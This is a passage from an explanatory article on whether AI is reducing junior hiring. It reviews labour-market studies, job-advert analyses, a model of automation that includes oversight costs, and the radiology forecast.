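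When Lambert and Schindler looked at each cause separately, the junior share of new hires by 2025 was about 5 percentage points lower in occupations with much higher AI exposure, and also in occupations that were much easier to do from home. When they included both measures in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

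This calculation compares jobs that are similar in one respect and different in the other, such as two jobs that people can do equally well from home but that AI can do to different degrees. Such pairs are hard to find because the two measures are closely correlated. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) notes that the correlation is 0.7, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. When two causes overlap this much, small differences in how well researchers measure each one can determine which appears to matter.

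Remote work could plausibly hurt juniors because it makes them harder to train. Research that Steele and Cruz cite suggests that it also helps companies adopt AI, because a company that has written down its procedures for staff at home can more easily give them to a machine. If so, some of what Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work could be an effect of the AI that remote work helped companies adopt. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also took account of remote work, and the gap they found remained.

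The job market for junior workers and AI-exposed occupations seems to have weakened before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that ChatGPT did not start the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that he thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in monthly unemployment insurance records, with the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations rising from early 2022 and levelling off after ChatGPT appeared. The rise tracked US interest rates, which the central bank began to increase at about the same time. AI seemed to have a large effect when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out, but once they took rates into account, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing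 more.

The decline's early start is strong evidence that something other than ChatGPT began it, but weaker evidence about why the gap for young workers kept widening in 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records end in October 2025, before the most capable agents arrived.

### Graduates, Germany and the rest of the world

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, warned in 2026 that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the US government's monthly household survey.

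Fairlie and Wu compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The summer rate didn't spike in 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or among young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. Including these graduates raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

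Fink's forecast was therefore wrong for its first summer. But Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with a 19% gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a care worker still counts as employed, and young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs. Their comparisons with earlier summers and with young people without degrees could also hide part of an AI effect. If junior hiring had already fallen by 2023, some of those earlier summers were weak for hiring too, and young people without degrees also seem to have lost jobs in exposed occupations.

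Evidence from other countries is mixed. Rost and Stephany describe a German study by Arntz and colleagues, who found slightly lower employment among workers aged 20 to 29 in exposed occupations. Once they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause, the difference could be due to chance. A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues found a decline among young workers.

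Ando and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) analysed more than 700 million online job adverts from 110 economies. Demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by around 6% on average relative to less exposed ones, and by nearly 10% towards the end of the period, according to SunStar's *IMF: AI shifts jobs, raises demand for new skills*. The drop was largest in rich countries. According to Rost and Stephany, it was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

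These studies count different things, and each count can mislead in its own way:

| Study | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people on payrolls in ADP's records | The gaps are larger there than in national surveys |
| Lambert and Schindler | The junior share of new hires and adverts | The share also falls if companies simply hire more seniors |
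| Frank and colleagues | Claims for unemployment insurance | People looking for their first job usually can't claim |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates without a job | It misses graduates who settle for a worse job |
| Arntz and colleagues | Employment of Germans in their twenties | A modest effect may be hard to detect in a recession |
| Ando and colleagues | Online adverts | One advert can fill several posts, or none |

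Junior hiring has clearly declined in the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, but it is unclear how much of the decline is due to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, concludes that AI has probably had a small effect on total employment so far and may be partly responsible for the tough job market for graduates.

Some companies that spend heavily on AI have been hiring juniors. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial services company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. In the third that spent most on AI, headcount grew by 10.2% in the two years after they started spending on it, mainly in entry-level roles. But that spending averaged only $33 per employee per month. Steele and Cruz doubt that such a small amount caused the growth, and fast-growing companies may buy more of everything.

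### Do adverts ask for judgement?

Job adverts show what employers look for in applicants as well as how many people they want to hire. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses a database of nearly all online job adverts in the US to compare junior and senior software posts before and after ChatGPT's release. It classes posts requiring up to three years' experience as junior and those requiring four or more as senior.

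Over the following year, junior adverts fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work. Employers also asked for more experience, mostly under the same job titles. In the remaining junior adverts, they put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialised AI skills.

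These skills are useful for checking an AI's work, so the adverts somewhat support the idea that judgement is in greater demand. But they don't show that employers wanted judgement to check AI. An employer with more applicants than posts can also be more selective.

The two findings may also overlap. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior adverts, and employers raise the experience requirement on eight of the junior ones from three years to four. There are now 92 junior and 108 senior adverts, so the ratio of junior to senior adverts has fallen by 15%, although the total is unchanged. For a new graduate, this is much the same as if the eight posts had disappeared.

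Outside software, job adverts increasingly mention AI. Ando and colleagues identified 51 new AI-related skills that have quickly grown in popularity since 2023. SunStar's examples include prompt engineering, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up information before it answers. Most of these skills are for using or building AI systems rather than checking them.

In a separate IMF report on Asia, only about 6% of firms asked for such skills, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles*. Demand for workers was growing faster at those firms than at others, even in AI-exposed occupations. The skills needn't be the cause, since firms that are already growing may be better able to experiment.

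Some jobs consist entirely of overseeing AI, such as remote assistants for robotaxis or the "AI trainers" that a few companies have created. But the job adverts provide little evidence that such jobs are common. Counts of AI skills in adverts could also leave out oversight that employers add to existing jobs.

The pressure on reviewers is easier to see inside companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but this only partly led to more finished software or changes in employment. With agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revising.

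So far, companies short of review time seem at least as likely to be giving the work to existing staff as to be hiring more reviewers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, US workers highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find or change jobs, compared with other workers, but switch activities within their jobs noticeably more often. This fits the evidence that oversight mostly grows inside existing jobs, although the new activities may have nothing to do with AI.

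### Why losses might show up before gains

AI may be creating jobs that don't yet appear in the statistics. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that payroll data show the jobs a technology removes sooner than the jobs it creates. An existing company already has customers and procedures, so it can use AI to save labour at once. An entrepreneur who uses AI to build a new product still has to test it, find buyers and grow before hiring anyone.

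Their model includes the cost of oversight. A company gives a task to AI if the computing plus a person's time for review and correction costs less than having a person do the task. Suppose a product takes 100 hour-long tasks at $40 an hour. For each task, AI needs $4 of computing and 12 minutes of review, which cost $8. At $12 against $40, the company automates every task AI can do, which we'll say is half of them. The product now takes

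50 + (50 × 0.2) = 60 hours

of human work, ten of them spent on review. To keep everyone as busy as before, the company must sell two-thirds more. If each task needed 45 minutes of review instead, AI would still be slightly cheaper, at $34, but the product would take 87.5 hours, and selling 14% more would be enough. Heavy oversight therefore preserves jobs in the short run, and better AI that needs less checking removes them, unless sales grow.

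In the model, paid hours fall temporarily because sales take time to grow. If a large efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately. If the same gain is spread over seven years, as Esposito and Zhang think is happening with AI, they fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

They support the argument with US data on computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million on balance. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42% of payroll workers. By 1982, older firms in the industries most exposed to automation were already shrinking relative to older firms in other industries. The later growth of new firms in those exposed industries is much less certain and could be due to chance.

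This history also suggests why a job title such as "AI overseer" might be slow to appear. In 1990, 13 years after the first mass-market personal computers, only 3.8% of US labour was in job titles added during the previous decade. By 2000, 11.4% was in titles added during the 1990s.

The argument is hard to test now. Esposito and Zhang looked for the same pattern in job flows up to early 2026 and found no link between AI exposure and either job losses or new jobs. Their model predicts this when a technology spreads slowly, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. The argument also doesn't help someone who graduates during the dip, and new firms may use AI from the start and hire fewer people than new firms did in the 1980s. Both researchers work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train and evaluate AI, so their employer benefits if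 human work remains in demand.

### Where would future overseers learn?

If companies eventually want more overseers, somebody will have to train them. Researchers at Seoul National University interviewed 14 South Korean software engineers, seven seniors and seven students, according to Help Net Security's *AI took more than junior developer jobs and the bill comes later* (2026). One founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He also said he owed his own career to years of writing code as instructed, debugging and testing.

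Companies give juniors small bug fixes to train them, not because the fixes are valuable. A junior does them badly, a senior explains what went wrong, and the junior gradually learns to recognise bad work. One senior thought juniors could no longer learn from bad examples, and a student said much the same. Universities may not fill the gap. One student stopped doing assignments unaided because everyone else was using a chatbot and getting almost perfect marks.

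The founder's experience is a poor guide to the long-term harm, because it takes years to appear. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 seniors, 40 of whom retire each year. If it takes seven years to become a senior and half of all juniors leave along the way, employers must hire 80 juniors a year to keep the number of seniors steady. If they cut junior hiring by a fifth, to 64, the number of seniors doesn't change for seven years. After that, only 32 new seniors arrive each year while 40 retire, so ten years later the occupation has 920 seniors, or 8% fewer.

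That is a shortage only if employers' need for experienced overseers falls more slowly than the supply. If AI reviewers have taken over a tenth of the seniors' work by then, 920 is more than enough.

Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a trained junior can move to a rival. Managers may not think about this when they answer questions about hiring. Rost and Stephany had planned to ask early in their survey how important juniors were for developing future skilled workers, but they moved the question to the end because they worried it would make managers think about the long term and so change their other answers.

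Managers in their experiment were less willing to replace a new employee with AI when the entry-level work required judgement. This suggests that companies could keep hiring juniors by starting them on harder tasks, with more supervision. The software adverts show employers moving in this direction, but they ask for applicants who already have the experience.

### What happened to the radiologists

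Radiology is the longest-running test of a forecast that AI would replace an expert's judgement. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

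Software that reads scans does only part of a radiologist's job, because radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and talk to patients. Hospitals have also ordered more scans, enough to keep radiologists busy checking them. That could change if health authorities let AI read routine scans alone, as one of the forecasts for 2035 assumes.

The radiologists' case also shows the harm a wrong forecast can do. If students had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would now have fewer people able to check the AI, because a US student who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025 or 2026.

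Leaders of AI companies have made broader forecasts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Job losses by late 2026 are nowhere near that, but the five years don't end until 2030. According to Fairlie and Wu, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now.

The IMF's job-advert data suggest that better AI doesn't automatically mean fewer jobs. Demand for workers in exposed occupations fell until AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour, then stayed roughly level as AI became able to do longer ones. Employers may have found that they still need people for the rest of the job, or they may not yet have reorganised their work around agents that can run for a day. Most Asian firms hadn't begun asking for AI skills by April 2026.
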